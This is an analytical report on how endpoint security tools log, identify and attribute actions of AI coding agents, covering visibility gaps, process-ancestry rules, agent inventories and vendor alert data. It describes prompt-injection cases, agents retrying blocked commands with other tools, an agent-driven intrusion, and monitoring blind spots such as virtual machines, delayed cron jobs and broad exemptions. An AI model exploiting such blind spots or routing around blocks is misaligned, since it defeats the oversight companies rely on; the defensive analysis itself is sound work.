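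Products also differ in how they log deletions. Trend Micro's Linux sensor does not record them by default, and customers who want them have to contact support. Sysmon has two deletion events, one of which also archives the deleted file. With that option, someone could have restored the `.env.old` file that agents deleted in Qu and colleagues' tidying test.

**Network connections.** Sysmon doesn't log network connections by default because there are so many. On a Windows machine with default Sysmon settings, Griggs's remote-server test might therefore leave no trace of the MCP server except perhaps a DNS query, the lookup that turns a server's name into a numeric address. A reply in the Microsoft forum discussion *Custom data collection in MDE* says that Defender's standard network table is always on and attributes each connection to a process. This is the largest difference between the two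 products for detecting remote tools.

**Virtual machines and containers.** Many Windows developers work in Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL 2), which runs Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Canale and Soulis tested their own Windows detector, and it missed an agent inside WSL 2. A sensor in the Windows kernel has the same problem, because the Linux processes make their system calls to the virtual machine's kernel.

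Microsoft's Defender plug-in for WSL 2 sends file, process and network events to the same console. The plug-in can take up to 30 minutes to register a new WSL 2 instance, so one that runs only briefly may never appear. It does not support ARM64 processors, and Microsoft does not guarantee visibility with a custom Linux kernel. Analysts also can't use Defender's response commands inside WSL 2, so they may be able to watch an agent there but not stop it through the plug-in.

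A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from the rest of the system. Whether a sensor on the host can record what an agent does in a container depends largely on the host's operating system. On Linux, containers normally share the host's kernel, so an eBPF sensor on the host can record their system calls. On Windows and Mac laptops, Linux containers usually run inside a virtual machine, where the host's sensor cannot monitor them.

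Some agents come with their own virtual machine. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, can still run locally in existing desktop installations. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that the agent loop, web requests and file operations in connected folders then run directly on the computer, while shell commands and code that Claude writes run in a Linux virtual machine. Anthropic confirms that EDR tools cannot inspect the virtual machine, and advises companies that rely on endpoint visibility to consider this before deploying Cowork. The endpoint logs of a local session would thus contain file events when Claude edits a document, but no process events for the commands it runs.

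The virtual machine protects the user by making it harder for a bad command to damage the host, but its isolation also hides the command from EDR there. EDR can still monitor the machine from outside. For example, Elastic's *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* is a detection rule for programs that modify the files the virtual machine boots from.

**Work on other computers.** New Cowork sessions run on Anthropic's servers by default. If a session needs a local file, the Claude desktop app opens it, so the laptop's logs may show the app's file activity but none of the session's commands. Similarly, when an agent uses a tool on a remote MCP server, the logs don't show what the tool does there. No sensor setting can fix this, because the sensor only records activity on the laptop. The company has to get records from the service or the agent program instead.

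**Delayed actions.** Sometimes a sensor records all the events but not the connection between them. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and schedule it with `cron`, the standard Linux program for running jobs at set times. An hour later, `cron` starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker and gives them a shell on the machine. The agent may have exited long before, and the parent of the new shell is `cron`. An analyst who looks only at the agent's descendants would see two files being written and miss the attack.

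### Is agent telemetry special?

Griggs concludes that AI command-line tools are nothing special in telemetry, and this is right about the format. Sensors were recording every kind of event seen in the tests long before coding agents existed. Hernández and Lo Prete agree that many existing detections, such as those for reverse shells (the kind of connection the `cron` script opens), work on agents without changes to the detections.

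The conclusion is less well supported as a claim about how much an analyst will see. Griggs tested one agent performing one harmless action, creating a file, which is among the actions that sensors record best. If Claude Code had instead read a file with its built-in tool, neither Sysmon nor Trend Micro's sensor in its standard mode would have logged the read. The premise that sensors record effects and not reasons therefore overstates what they record, because they also omit many effects.

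Even the rules that identify an agent's process need updating as the tools change. Claude Code appears as `node` in Griggs's records. By March 2026, Hernández and Lo Prete found it running as a bundled program built with Bun, a different JavaScript runtime, while Gemini CLI ran under Node and Codex was a standalone program written in Rust. A rule that looked for `node` with `claude` in its command line would have worked at first but could have stopped matching Claude Code by the following year without producing an error.

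Griggs's caveat about unpredictability concerned machines with different MCP servers. Bao and colleagues go further and say that the same request produces a different, unpredictable set of system actions on every run.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much variation remains when the tools stay the same. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, for 1,140 runs in total. The tasks involved things like calendars, contacts and email, and the simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models. For two runs with tool sequences *s* and *s*′, the similarity was

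1 − *d*(*s*, *s*′) / max(|*s*|, |*s*′|)

where *d* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tool names into the other, and |*s*| is the length of a sequence. The average was 0.87, so the models mostly used the same tools in the same order. Yagubyan also compared the arguments at each step, dividing the number of settings that two calls shared by the number that appeared in either. That average was lower, at 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 for deliberately ambiguous requests.

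Given these numbers, "unpredictable" seems somewhat too strong a word for how agents choose tools. The numbers are less reassuring for endpoint logs, because a coding agent uses the shell as a single tool and passes the entire command as its argument. Two runs that each used the shell five times would get a perfect score for tool sequence even if they shared no commands, and the sensor records the commands. The lower figure for arguments is therefore probably the better guide, although Yagubyan didn't test coding tasks and the models were already fairly old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the newest.

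What the logs record also varies between machines. A rule that detects files created by the Claude Code process might work well on a machine where the agent has only its built-in tools. On a machine with a local file-writing server, the same prompt could cause a Python process two steps down the process tree to create the file, and the rule would miss it. With a remote server, there might be no file event on the machine at all.

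## Identifying which agent, tool or person acted

When a Python process creates a file on a laptop, an analyst may need to know whether an AI agent was running, whether the agent or the user started the command, and which tool or MCP server carried it out. Each answer needs different evidence. For example, a company can know that Claude Code is installed on a laptop but not whether Claude Code or the user deleted a folder.

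Most ways of judging an agent's actions depend on knowing which actions are the agent's. For example, a company has to recognise its approved agent before it can exempt that agent from a rule or apply a stricter one. Identifying who or what acted doesn't establish whether the action was wanted.

### Is this program an agent?

Well-known products are fairly easy to recognise. On the workstation in Canale and Soulis's study, Claude Code left an executable in a known folder, a connection to addresses that Anthropic reserves for its API, an editor extension, an `npm` package, and folders of settings and history. A short home-made Python agent on the same machine left only a connection and a shell, and its process was `python.exe`, like that of any other Python script.

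The obvious way to find the home-made agent is by its behaviour, since it keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that this can't work by itself. They describe what an observer can learn about a running program *p* as a pair

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

where *β* is behaviour and *ι* is identity. Behaviour includes the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number, timing and volume of network connections. Identity consists of strings that name a particular product or service, such as a publisher's signature, a package name or the host name of a server. Generic names such as `python.exe` count as behaviour, because they identify a kind of program and not a product.

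Two programs *a* and *b* are "behavioural twins" if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) but *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). A detector that uses only behaviour is a function *f* of *β*, so it must classify both programs the same way. If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or wrongly flags *b*. More training data would not help, because the detector's input is identical for both.

A Python script might keep an encrypted connection to Anthropic's API, send a request every five seconds and pass a command to a shell after each one. If it contacted PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead, it would be an ordinary automation script, although the interpreter, shell and timing of requests would be the same.

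The proof is trivial, as the paper says. Its importance depends on how many real programs look almost the same as agents in the logs. A developer's computer has many of them. `npm install` combines encrypted connections with shells in much the same way as an agent, and the code editor VS Code keeps connections open while its built-in terminal runs commands.

Canale and Soulis concede that a real agent and a real package script may not be twins, because *β* includes timings that could differ between them. A language model sends its answer in small pieces, which gives the traffic a recognisable pattern, and an agent tends to run its next command just after an answer ends. They cite AgentPrint, a system that identified which agent had produced a sample of encrypted traffic with an F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Such a system needs trained models and a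 place on the network to capture traffic, and it doesn't identify the process or the user. Still, the argument applies only to detectors that ignore these patterns.

It also doesn't show that EDR can't find agents, because EDR can use more than behaviour. Sensors routinely record program paths and command lines, and many also record the server names that programs look up. A rule for finding agents should therefore use those names.

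### Testing a detector that uses identity

Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows called Agent Detector. It scans the computer once an hour for processes connected to a known model service, then checks whether those processes have started a shell or interpreter. It also looks for installed products, MCP servers and models running locally. Its catalogue covers 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services and related hosts.

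The test used 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents by themselves (such as an MCP server with no agent attached) and 9 harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were look-alikes that ran the agents' scripts against other services, including PyPI. Most of the rest were developer tasks such as installing packages. All 24 ran five times on one laptop with a standard user's rights, and five more times as administrator.

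For comparison, they wrote two behavioural rules. The narrower one flags an interpreter or runtime, such as Python or Node.js, that has an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants. The broader one flags any program that has both. They also tried a list of known program names.

| Detector, with standard user rights | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
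| List of program names | 0 | 0 |
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three look-alikes and `npm install`. On the same workstation, the broader rule also flagged VS Code and Windows Explorer. Agent Detector flagged none of the look-alikes, but this was almost guaranteed because it looks for contact with known model services and the look-alikes made none. The result confirms the argument, but a company can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect. A harder test would include many harmless programs that share network addresses with model providers, since the detector could wrongly flag those as agents.

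The perfect score for finding agents also overstates the detector's reliability. An agent counts as found if the detector caught it in most of the five runs, and two agents were caught in only three. One of the two contacted OpenAI, and the evidence of that sometimes expired before the first scan. The other closed its connection between requests, and the researchers found it in 15 of 40 scans made at random moments. They missed it in every administrator run, which they attribute to the timing of the scans rather than the change in rights.

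Canale and Soulis also changed the detector after seeing its results. The first version flagged a harmless loop of `git` commands because the loop had inherited a setting with the address of a model service. The next version missed all four agents whose providers use a content-delivery network, a set of servers that carries traffic for many unrelated services. They fixed both faults and ran the test again. Five of the 21 results on agents and harmless workloads therefore show that the fixes work, but are not independent evidence of accuracy. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this and don't use the test to rank the detectors.

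Three more agents were not identified at all. One reached its model through a relay, an intermediate server whose address was not in the catalogue. Another ran for five seconds and exited before the scan. The third was the agent inside WSL 2. The relay case fits the look-alike argument that an agent becomes hard to tell from ordinary automation when it hides the identity of its model service. Both behavioural rules flagged the relay agent, but they would also have flagged a harmless script that used the same kind of connection.

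Agent Detector's most serious limit in everyday use is its reliance on the DNS cache, the temporary list in which Windows keeps recently looked-up server names and their addresses. The detector needs this list to work out which service a process is using when the provider shares its addresses with other services. Entries last one to five minutes, but a connection can stay open for an hour. The researchers watched twelve long-lived connections for six minutes each, and after 295 seconds the detector could no longer attribute any of them. Every scan in the main test came seconds after the agent started, but an hourly scan would usually come too late, except for providers such as Anthropic that reserve addresses for their own API.

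An EDR sensor could avoid much of this problem because it records events as they happen. Canale and Soulis suggest, but did not test, a rule for processes that look up a model service and then start a shell. Sysmon can record the lookup together with the process that made it. The rule should catch the five-second agent, but it would miss the unlisted relay and the agent in WSL 2.

### Did the agent or the person start the command?

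Suppose the analyst knows that an agent is running and wants to find out whether it was behind a particular alert. The usual method is to follow the process ancestry upwards. A detection rule that Elastic (2026) publishes as *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* automates this for alerts from the company's own sensor:

1. Every five minutes, the rule reads the last nine minutes of alerts and process events.
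2. It looks for records in which the parent process has the name of an AI tool, such as `claude`, `codex` or `cursor`. It counts `node` only if the command line contains `openclaw`, `moltbot` or `clawdbot`, the names that one personal agent has used.
3. It saves the parent's entity ID, which identifies one run of one program. The operating system's own process numbers are less suitable, because the system reuses them.
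4. Each alert comes with a list of the entity IDs of the process's ancestors. The rule keeps the alert if this list includes an ID saved in step 3.
5. It discards nine named kinds of detection, groups the rest by computer and AI tool, and raises a new alert if a group contains at least two different detections.

Suppose Claude Code starts the shell `zsh`, the shell starts Python, and Python starts `curl`, which triggers an alert. A rule that checked only the parent of `curl` would find Python. Elastic's rule gets Claude Code's entity ID from the event for `zsh`, then finds the same ID among the ancestors of `curl`.

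In the rule's first version, from February, the last step let single alerts through and discarded only four kinds of detection (Elastic, 2026). The stricter current version presumably reduces the noise from ordinary development work. It also no longer produces an alert for a hijacked agent that triggers only one kind of detection, although the original alert remains in the queue.

The method depends heavily on process names. Elastic's rule would not have matched Claude Code in Griggs's records, but it should match the newer, bundled version, as long as the process is called `claude`. The rule also lists `gemini-cli`, but when Gemini CLI runs under Node, the process name in the log would probably be `node`.

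The nine-minute window can also cause the rule to miss an agent that is still active. If an agent opened a shell an hour ago and has been sending commands to it ever since, there may be no recent event with the agent as the direct parent. The rule then has no entity ID to look for, even though the agent is in the alert's list of ancestors. A longer window would reduce this problem but would require searching more data.

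Ancestry also works better for command-line agents than for agents in code editors. With a command-line agent, the person usually types into a shell above the agent in the process tree, and the agent's commands run in shells below it. But Elastic's list also includes Cursor and Windsurf, which are code editors with built-in terminals. If a developer types `rm -r build` in the editor's terminal, the command descends from the editor, as it would if the editor's agent had issued it. An analyst who attributes every descendant of Cursor to the agent will sometimes blame the agent for what the developer did.

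The processes above the agent in the tree can also be useful. The agent's parent would normally be the user's shell, but in an attack such as s1ngularity, where the attackers supplied the prompt, it might be a package's install script. The agent's own commands could look the same in both cases.

Canale and Soulis ran into a related problem because they used an AI coding agent to run their tests. When one of the test programs started an MCP server, Agent Detector attributed the server to the coding agent. This was correct, since the coding agent was an ancestor of the server, but the researchers wanted to know which test program was responsible. They solved this by starting each test program through a small launcher that exited immediately, which left the program with no living ancestor.

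### Where the chain breaks

The launcher worked because Agent Detector examines only processes running when it scans. An EDR sensor that stored the earlier process events could have reconstructed the chain. Other breaks in the chain also affect sensors that record continuously.

Some programs pass their work to a background service that is already running. On Linux, for example, when an agent runs `docker run`, a small client program sends the Docker service a request to create a container. The container's processes descend from the service, so the log contains both the agent's command and the new processes, but process ancestry doesn't connect them.

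**Scheduled and startup jobs.** The `cron` attack described by Bao and colleagues breaks the chain in this way, and something similar happened on a real Mac in Elastic's tunnelling case from July 2026. The startup items were LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs in the background, and one was a watchdog that ran every 60 seconds. Elastic's sensor also raised alerts about `ngrok`, a tunnelling program. The earliest alerts had a shell as the parent, but some later activity appeared under `launchd`, the macOS program that starts background jobs. An analyst who followed only the descendants of Claude Code would lose track of the tunnel at that point.

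A user can close an agent in the evening and continue the same conversation the next morning. The agent then runs as a new process, with a new entity ID and no link to the previous day's process in its ancestry. If the agent downloaded a program on the first day and ran it on the second, the two steps would appear in the log under separate runs.

An analyst can often repair a break in the process tree by hand. In the Mac case, the agent's shells wrote the LaunchAgent files and `launchd` later read them, so the file path connects the shells' activity to `launchd`'s. This works if the sensor recorded the write and the company still has the event. It is much slower than following an intact process tree, so analysts are unlikely to do it for every alert.

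### Which tool or MCP server was responsible?

The host starts a local MCP server as a child process, so you can often identify the server from its command line. Nebulock, a threat-hunting company, recommends looking for an AI application that starts `node`, `npx`, `uvx` or `python3` with `@modelcontextprotocol/`, `mcp-server-` or `mcp-remote` in the command line.

The last of these is the name of a local program that connects an AI application to a remote MCP server. Nebulock points out that the program's command line contains the server's full web address. This tells an analyst much more than Griggs's remote test did, where Claude Code connected directly and the log showed only an address and a port. But these command lines often contain access tokens too, so the company's security logs store working credentials.

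The three strings work for servers that follow common naming habits. Griggs's local server started with `uv run --with fastmcp fastmcp run`, followed by the path of a script called `server.py`. Nebulock's pattern would miss it unless a folder in that path happened to match. The agent's configuration file would list the server, but checking configuration files can miss servers too. Agent Detector reads only those in the user's profile, so it misses servers that a developer has declared inside a project folder.

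Identifying the server doesn't identify the tool, because one server may offer tools for reading, moving and deleting files that all run in the same process. If the log shows that this process deleted a file, the delete tool is the most likely cause, but the move tool might also delete the original after copying it. The agent's own records include the name of the tool that the model called.

Nebulock also proposes a rule of thumb for detecting credential theft on computers with MCP servers. It argues that legitimate access to stored credentials comes directly from the AI application. If the parent of the command that reads the credentials is `node`, `python3` or another MCP process, Nebulock takes this to mean that other code is in control and treats the access as "active compromise".

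This rule would produce false alarms for any agent that runs as `node`, as Claude Code did in Griggs's records. Canale and Soulis list Node.js and Python among the usual host processes for command-line agents. These agents have ordinary reasons to read credentials. For example, Elastic recorded a command that read the item "Claude Code-credentials" from the Mac's keychain (its store of passwords and keys) and printed the access token. This is documented as normal Claude Code behaviour. When a version of Claude Code that runs under Node issues this command directly, the parent is `node` and Nebulock's rule flags it as a compromise.

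The rule can also miss real theft. An agent that follows injected instructions will often use its ordinary shell tool, so the process chain might be `claude`, then `zsh`, then the command that reads the keychain. The command's direct parent is then a shell, and the nearest AI program is the trusted application. Elastic describes a Cursor agent session that tried to extract decrypted keychain contents, including credentials for MCP connections, before endpoint controls blocked it. An analyst who trusted the AI application to access credentials could have dismissed the attempt.

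Part of the problem is that Nebulock's explanation describes remote MCP servers as issuing tool calls that execute locally, when a remote server's tools normally run on the remote machine. If text from the server leads the model to run a local command, that command descends from the agent, not from `mcp-remote`. If a bug in `mcp-remote` let a server inject commands, however, `node` would be the parent. The rule is therefore a reasonable clue for detecting command injection through such a bug, but a poor one for detecting prompt injection.

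Nebulock says that no single behaviour is sufficient evidence. It regards a compromise as confirmed when an MCP server starts, a connection goes to an unfamiliar remote server, and something reads credentials, all on the same computer in the same session. This is better evidence than the parent process alone, but "confirmed" still seems too strong. A developer who tries a new company's MCP server on the day Claude Code reads its own token could produce all three. Looking up which script `node` is running and which credential it requested would help more. An agent reading its own token is much less worrying than a file-search server reading the token for the company's cloud account.

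### Inventories of agents

Security companies now offer to keep a list of the agents on a company's computers. In June, Shteinberg's *The next frontier in endpoint security* (2026) announced a preview of this feature for Microsoft Defender. The preview recognised more than 20 types of local agent on Windows and macOS, including command-line agents, code editors, desktop assistants and programs that run models locally. By October, Microsoft was extending coverage to 60 types, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026).

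Each entry in the inventory includes the user, the device, related processes and some of the agent's settings, such as whether it approves its own actions. Security staff can search this information together with the ordinary telemetry. Shteinberg suggests a rule that raises an alert when a new agent with risky settings appears on the computer of a user with privileged access. This could warn a company before the agent does any harm.

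According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Canale and Soulis, Defender identifies an agent when it observes the agent's process running, and treats an agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type. If the same person ran two Claude Code sessions in different project folders on the same laptop, the inventory would list them as one agent. An analyst could use the inventory to find out whether that person uses Claude Code, but not which session deleted a particular file.

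They also object that this kind of discovery depends on a list of products, so it misses home-made scripts. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft plans to give identities to "previously unknown agents" that its security sensors discover, which might narrow this gap. But a sensor must first recognise a script as an agent, and the look-alike argument applies to that step.

Lists of products also go out of date. Using an early version of its catalogue, Agent Detector reported leftovers of GitHub's command-line agent on a computer where it wasn't installed, because VS Code had started using the same settings folder. A running process also doesn't show that anyone is using an agent. In the administrator scans, the detector found two active services under Windows's SYSTEM account, one for Claude's Cowork mode and one for Codex. Both run whether or not anyone has opened the application.

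### Separate accounts for agents

Most of these difficulties arise because the agent and the person share an account. Behaviour alone doesn't identify which of them acted. An operating system attaches an account to every process, so if the agent had its own account, an analyst could tell many of its actions from the person's without examining process ancestry.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview feature that runs each agent in a separate Windows session under its own account. One stated aim is to let people distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. The feature is off by default, and an administrator has to turn it on. The first agent to use it was Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in other applications.

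A more general system, Microsoft Execution Containers, followed in 2026. It runs agents, or the code they generate, within limits set by a developer or administrator. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes two forms of isolation that matter for attribution. With session isolation, the agent has a separate account, and Windows attributes everything in the container to it. With process isolation, the code runs in the user's own environment with restricted access to files and the network. Microsoft recommends process isolation for coding agents because it is faster, and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent has adopted it.

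Coding agents are therefore the least likely to get a separate account, although they produce much of the confusing telemetry. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* confirms that a coding agent runs in the user's session. As a partial substitute for a separate account, Windows can tag the agent's processes and their security tokens, which Windows uses to decide what a process may access. If the code editor applies these tags correctly and EDR products collect them, an analyst could separate the agent's commands from the developer's, even inside the editor.

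Microsoft made Execution Containers generally available on 7 October 2026. Its announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, said that Windows would "soon" let Entra, the company's identity service, help distinguish agents from users. NexPanamá's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* lists Entra identity support among the Windows features that Microsoft presented in November. Agents must also support the containers. JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida* (2026) reports that Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit and LM Studio supported them at the October launch, and that support from Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta's Muse was still to come.

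Execution Containers also work on macOS, where the process container uses the built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, according to IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. A sandbox restricts what a program can do without changing the account it runs under, so the events still carry the user's name. A company can create an ordinary second account on a Mac and run the agent under it, as NVIDIA recommends for coding agents in general. The developer then has to share the project folder and any necessary credentials with that account, and many won't do this because it is inconvenient.

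The table shows what an analyst could learn from the account name if an agent had a separate account.

| What happens | Account in the record |
|---|---|
| The agent schedules a job with `cron`, which runs an hour later | The agent's |
| The agent writes a script, and the user runs it the next day | The user's |
| The agent starts a local MCP server, which deletes a file | The agent's, unless the server has its own account |
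| Injected text makes the agent open a private file | The agent's, just as if the user had asked it to |
| The agent changes a customer record through a website, using the user's login | The agent's on the laptop, but the user's on the website |
| A home-made agent runs without a separate account | The user's |

A separate account helps most with the scheduled job, because the account name remains even when the process ancestry is broken. In the Mac case, if Claude Code had set up the tunnel entirely within its own account, activity under `launchd` would still have carried the agent's account name.

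In the website example, the agent needs a separate identity on the remote service as well as on the laptop. Microsoft is extending its Entra agent identities to local agents, partly so that a company can distinguish what a person did from what an agent did on that person's behalf. This only works for services that accept such an identity. If the agent uses a password or token that the user has copied into a settings file, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user.

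A company that gives its approved agents their own accounts can be fairly confident that actions under those accounts came from the agents or from programs they started. But it can't conclude that everything under a user's account came from the user, because any employee can still run a home-made agent, such as a script that calls a model. To rule that out, the company would need a way to recognise agents before it could prevent them from running under personal accounts.

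## Behaviour that matches known attacks

After tracing an action to an agent, an analyst can compare it with known attacks, which is the oldest way to judge it and still the main one in EDR. Two objections to conventional EDR apply to this method: that agents work through trusted programs with the user's own rights, and that an attack's effects also occur in ordinary work. Both are largely true, but trusted programs help an attack escape notice mainly when someone has configured the EDR product to trust them.

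### How a rule describes an attack

Many security companies organise their rules by MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It lists tactics, which are goals such as obtaining credentials, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. A behavioural rule checks whether events match a technique.

One known attack is the theft of saved browser passwords. Browsers on Windows have long protected passwords and cookies with the Data Protection API (DPAPI), a Windows feature that encrypts data with keys tied to the user's account. Any program that runs as the user can decrypt the data through DPAPI, and password-stealing malware does this. Sophos's Creds_3b rule blocks processes that use DPAPI to decrypt browser credentials.

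That condition doesn't depend on who started the process or why. It doesn't exempt trusted programs in general, so it applies to Microsoft's PowerShell, even when users are decrypting their own passwords, as they have every right to do. The rule works because, until recently, few legitimate programs other than browsers had a reason to do this, so P(*E* | *W*) in Bayes' rule was tiny. Each agent that decrypts browser data for a harmless reason increases that probability, which makes the same alert weaker evidence of an attack even if attacks are as common as before.

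The rules also apply when the attacker is an AI. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attacker's events. Elastic points out that its existing rules cover the kinds of behaviour involved, such as running code on a server, collecting credentials and moving on to other systems. Elastic matched its rules to these steps after the attack, so the exercise shows that the techniques were familiar, but not that the rules would have caught the agent in time.

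### A week of alerts from AI agents

The Sophos telemetry from June 2026 is the best published evidence on what happens when rules like these run on agent activity. It counts machines, so an agent that retries a blocked command fifty times on one laptop counts once. The table shows the share of rule hits for the main tactics.

| Tactic | Blocking rules | Silent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Credential access | 56.2% | Under 10% |
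| Execution (running code the way attackers do) | 28.8% | 11.1% |
| Evading defences | Under 4.1% | 38.5% |
| Communicating with outside servers | Under 4.1% | 34.0% |

Creds_3b accounted for 42.6 percent of the credential-access blocks. Sophos traced some of these blocks to GStack, a popular set of extra skills for coding agents. Its `/browse` skill lets the agent operate a browser. In the published example, Claude Code's shell started `browse.exe`, which started Node.js, which started PowerShell. PowerShell read encrypted data from its input, used DPAPI to decrypt it and wrote the result to its output. The skill presumably needed the user's cookies so that the automated browser would be logged in to the same websites.

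In another, more suspicious credential case, Claude Code shut down the running browser processes and then ran a Python script that opened the browser's credential stores. Password stealers often close browsers first too, because running browsers lock some of these files. The agent also used a Windows command that lists the logins saved in Credential Manager. Sophos says this would be enough on its own for one of its analysts to call the customer.

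Some of the other hits seem to reflect the age of the rules more than the agents' behaviour. One execution rule, more than five years old, looks for a way of formatting text in PowerShell that attackers used to disguise commands. Agents now write PowerShell that looks similar, and Sophos has since tightened the rule. A further 4.1 percent of the blocks came from a protection mode that stops programs with a low reputation. None of the programs Sophos examined appeared malicious. A program that an agent has just compiled always has a low reputation, since no other computer has run it.

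A change of tool after a block is weaker evidence of a live intruder now that, according to Sophos, harmless agents do this routinely. Analysts have tended to treat it as a sign of an intruder because a simple script would just fail. In the Codex case, an agent trying to fetch Python from python.org made its second attempt one second after the first and, when it gave up on `certutil.exe`, switched to `bitsadmin.exe` within three seconds.

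In at least one case Sophos couldn't tell what the agent was doing. Cursor used PowerShell to write a script into the Windows startup folder, and a rule blocked it. The file name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos did not have the script's contents.

These figures come with no count of machines, but the blocking figures probably describe only several dozen. The four credential rules have shares of 42.6, 36.2, 12.8 and 8.5 percent, and the smallest whole numbers that give these shares are 20, 17, 6 and 4, out of 47. The blocking shares for the tactics fit a total of 73 in the same way. Percentages from a sample of thousands would rarely fit such small totals. If the sample is this small, a single laptop could shift a share by more than a percentage point.

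A more serious problem is that Sophos does not say how many machines ran an agent without triggering any rule, so readers cannot calculate a false positive rate. They cannot calculate precision either, because that requires a verdict on every hit and Sophos discusses only a handful. Sophos calls the study a first pass and says the shift in its telemetry is not large yet.

The study counts only rule hits, so it also can't show how much harm the rules missed. In the study, the rules fired even when an agent had a good reputation.

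### The tunnel on the Mac

In Elastic's case from July 2026, several such rules fired on the developer's Mac on which Claude Code's shells set up a tunnel to a local application. In such a tunnel, a program on the laptop opens an outbound connection to a tunnelling service. The service assigns a public web address and sends visitors' requests back through the connection, so the user doesn't have to open the firewall.

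| Date | What happened | What Elastic's products raised |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Tunnelling and VPN programs appeared on the Mac | Malicious-file alerts |
| 21 July | A shell ran a Python script that requested analytics data | Suspicious Python Script Execution and Network Connection |
| 22 July | The agent started many more child processes than before | GenAI or MCP Server Child Process Execution |
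| 23 July | A shell logged in to an application at a temporary tunnel address and fetched a summary | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Top Level Domain |
| 23 July | `cloudflared`, a tunnelling program, published a local service | Unusual Network Connection to Suspicious Web Service |
| 23 July | The agent's shells installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running | Persistence via GenAI Tool |
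| 23 July | The session checked which related processes were running | Process Discovery via Built-In Applications |

A `curl` command requested the login page in a loop until it responded, then sent a user name and password and requested spending figures. The password was part of the command line, so anyone with access to the telemetry could read it. However, the alert that Elastic lists for this stage concerned the web address's top-level domain (presumably `.life`), so the command could have sent the same password to an application at a `.com` address without triggering that rule.

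Elastic says that no single rule in production covers the full sequence. The network rules check a connection's destination, and the persistence rule checks for a new startup item originating from an AI tool. The rule for child processes fires on almost anything an agent starts, including `git status`, so it is mainly useful for supplying process ancestry to other rules. A rule that required a login, a tunnel and a startup job together would have matched this case, but an attacker could avoid it by leaving out the login. The rule would also have to connect events from different processes over a long period.

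Elastic considers two explanations possible. In one, a developer has built a dashboard for advertising costs and wants to use it away from the laptop. The agent publishes it, tests that the login works and adds a watchdog to check that the public link stays up. In the other, somebody is using a trusted agent to expose an internal application through an anonymous service. In that case, the login loop resembles malware contacting its controller, and the background jobs maintain access after a restart.

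Several suspicious details are only weak evidence of an attack. The script contained status messages in Russian, which millions of developers speak. The website VirusTotal flags the tunnelling domains as suspicious because criminals use them, but people also use them to show clients unfinished websites. An innocent explanation seems somewhat more likely, since the background jobs belong to the same application and have plain names such as "server", "tunnel" and "watchdog", though an intruder could choose those names too. The quickest way to find out would be to ask the developer.

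### Three ways to handle alerts from trusted agents

A company that sees alerts like these every day can exempt its approved agents from the rules, keep every alert, or keep only the alerts about serious outcomes.

An administrator can exempt agents by adding one condition to Creds_3b that skips any process with `claude.exe` among its ancestors. The table shows the rule's results with and without this exemption for three chains of processes. The first chain comes from the Sophos telemetry, and the other two are hypothetical.

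| Chain of processes that ends in decrypting browser credentials | Original rule | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| `claude.exe` → `bash` → `browse.exe` → `node.exe` → `powershell.exe`, because the agent is operating a browser for the user | Blocks | Allows |
| `claude.exe` → `bash` → `powershell.exe`, because hidden text in a README told the agent to collect saved passwords | Blocks | Allows |
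| `invoice.exe` → `powershell.exe`, because the user opened a malicious attachment | Blocks | Blocks |

The exemption suppresses both the false alarm and any alert the rule would raise about a hijacked agent, because both come from processes with the same trusted ancestor. The original rule did not consider whether a program was trusted, so the administrator created this weakness by adding the exemption.

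A narrower exemption would allow the decryption only in processes descended from a verified copy of `browse.exe`, so the rule would block the second chain again. But a hijacked agent could still use the browsing skill to get into the user's logged-in accounts, and those events would match the harmless ones.

A broad exemption for an agent can cause harm even if nobody hijacks the agent. SentinelOne describes a case from March 2026 involving LiteLLM, a software package that passes requests to language models. Attackers had published two versions containing malware. On one customer's Mac, Claude Code updated LiteLLM to a malicious version as part of its normal work, and the package started Python with a command that decoded and ran hidden code. SentinelOne's sensor detected this pattern and killed the process, without relying on any prior knowledge that the package had been tampered with. The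 malware would otherwise have collected cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets and installed a background service.

This account comes from the vendor, in an article that promotes its product, and is inconsistent about whether the sensor stopped the malware before it ran or during execution. Either way, the malicious Python process was a descendant of Claude Code, so a company that had exempted all such descendants from this detection would have let it run.

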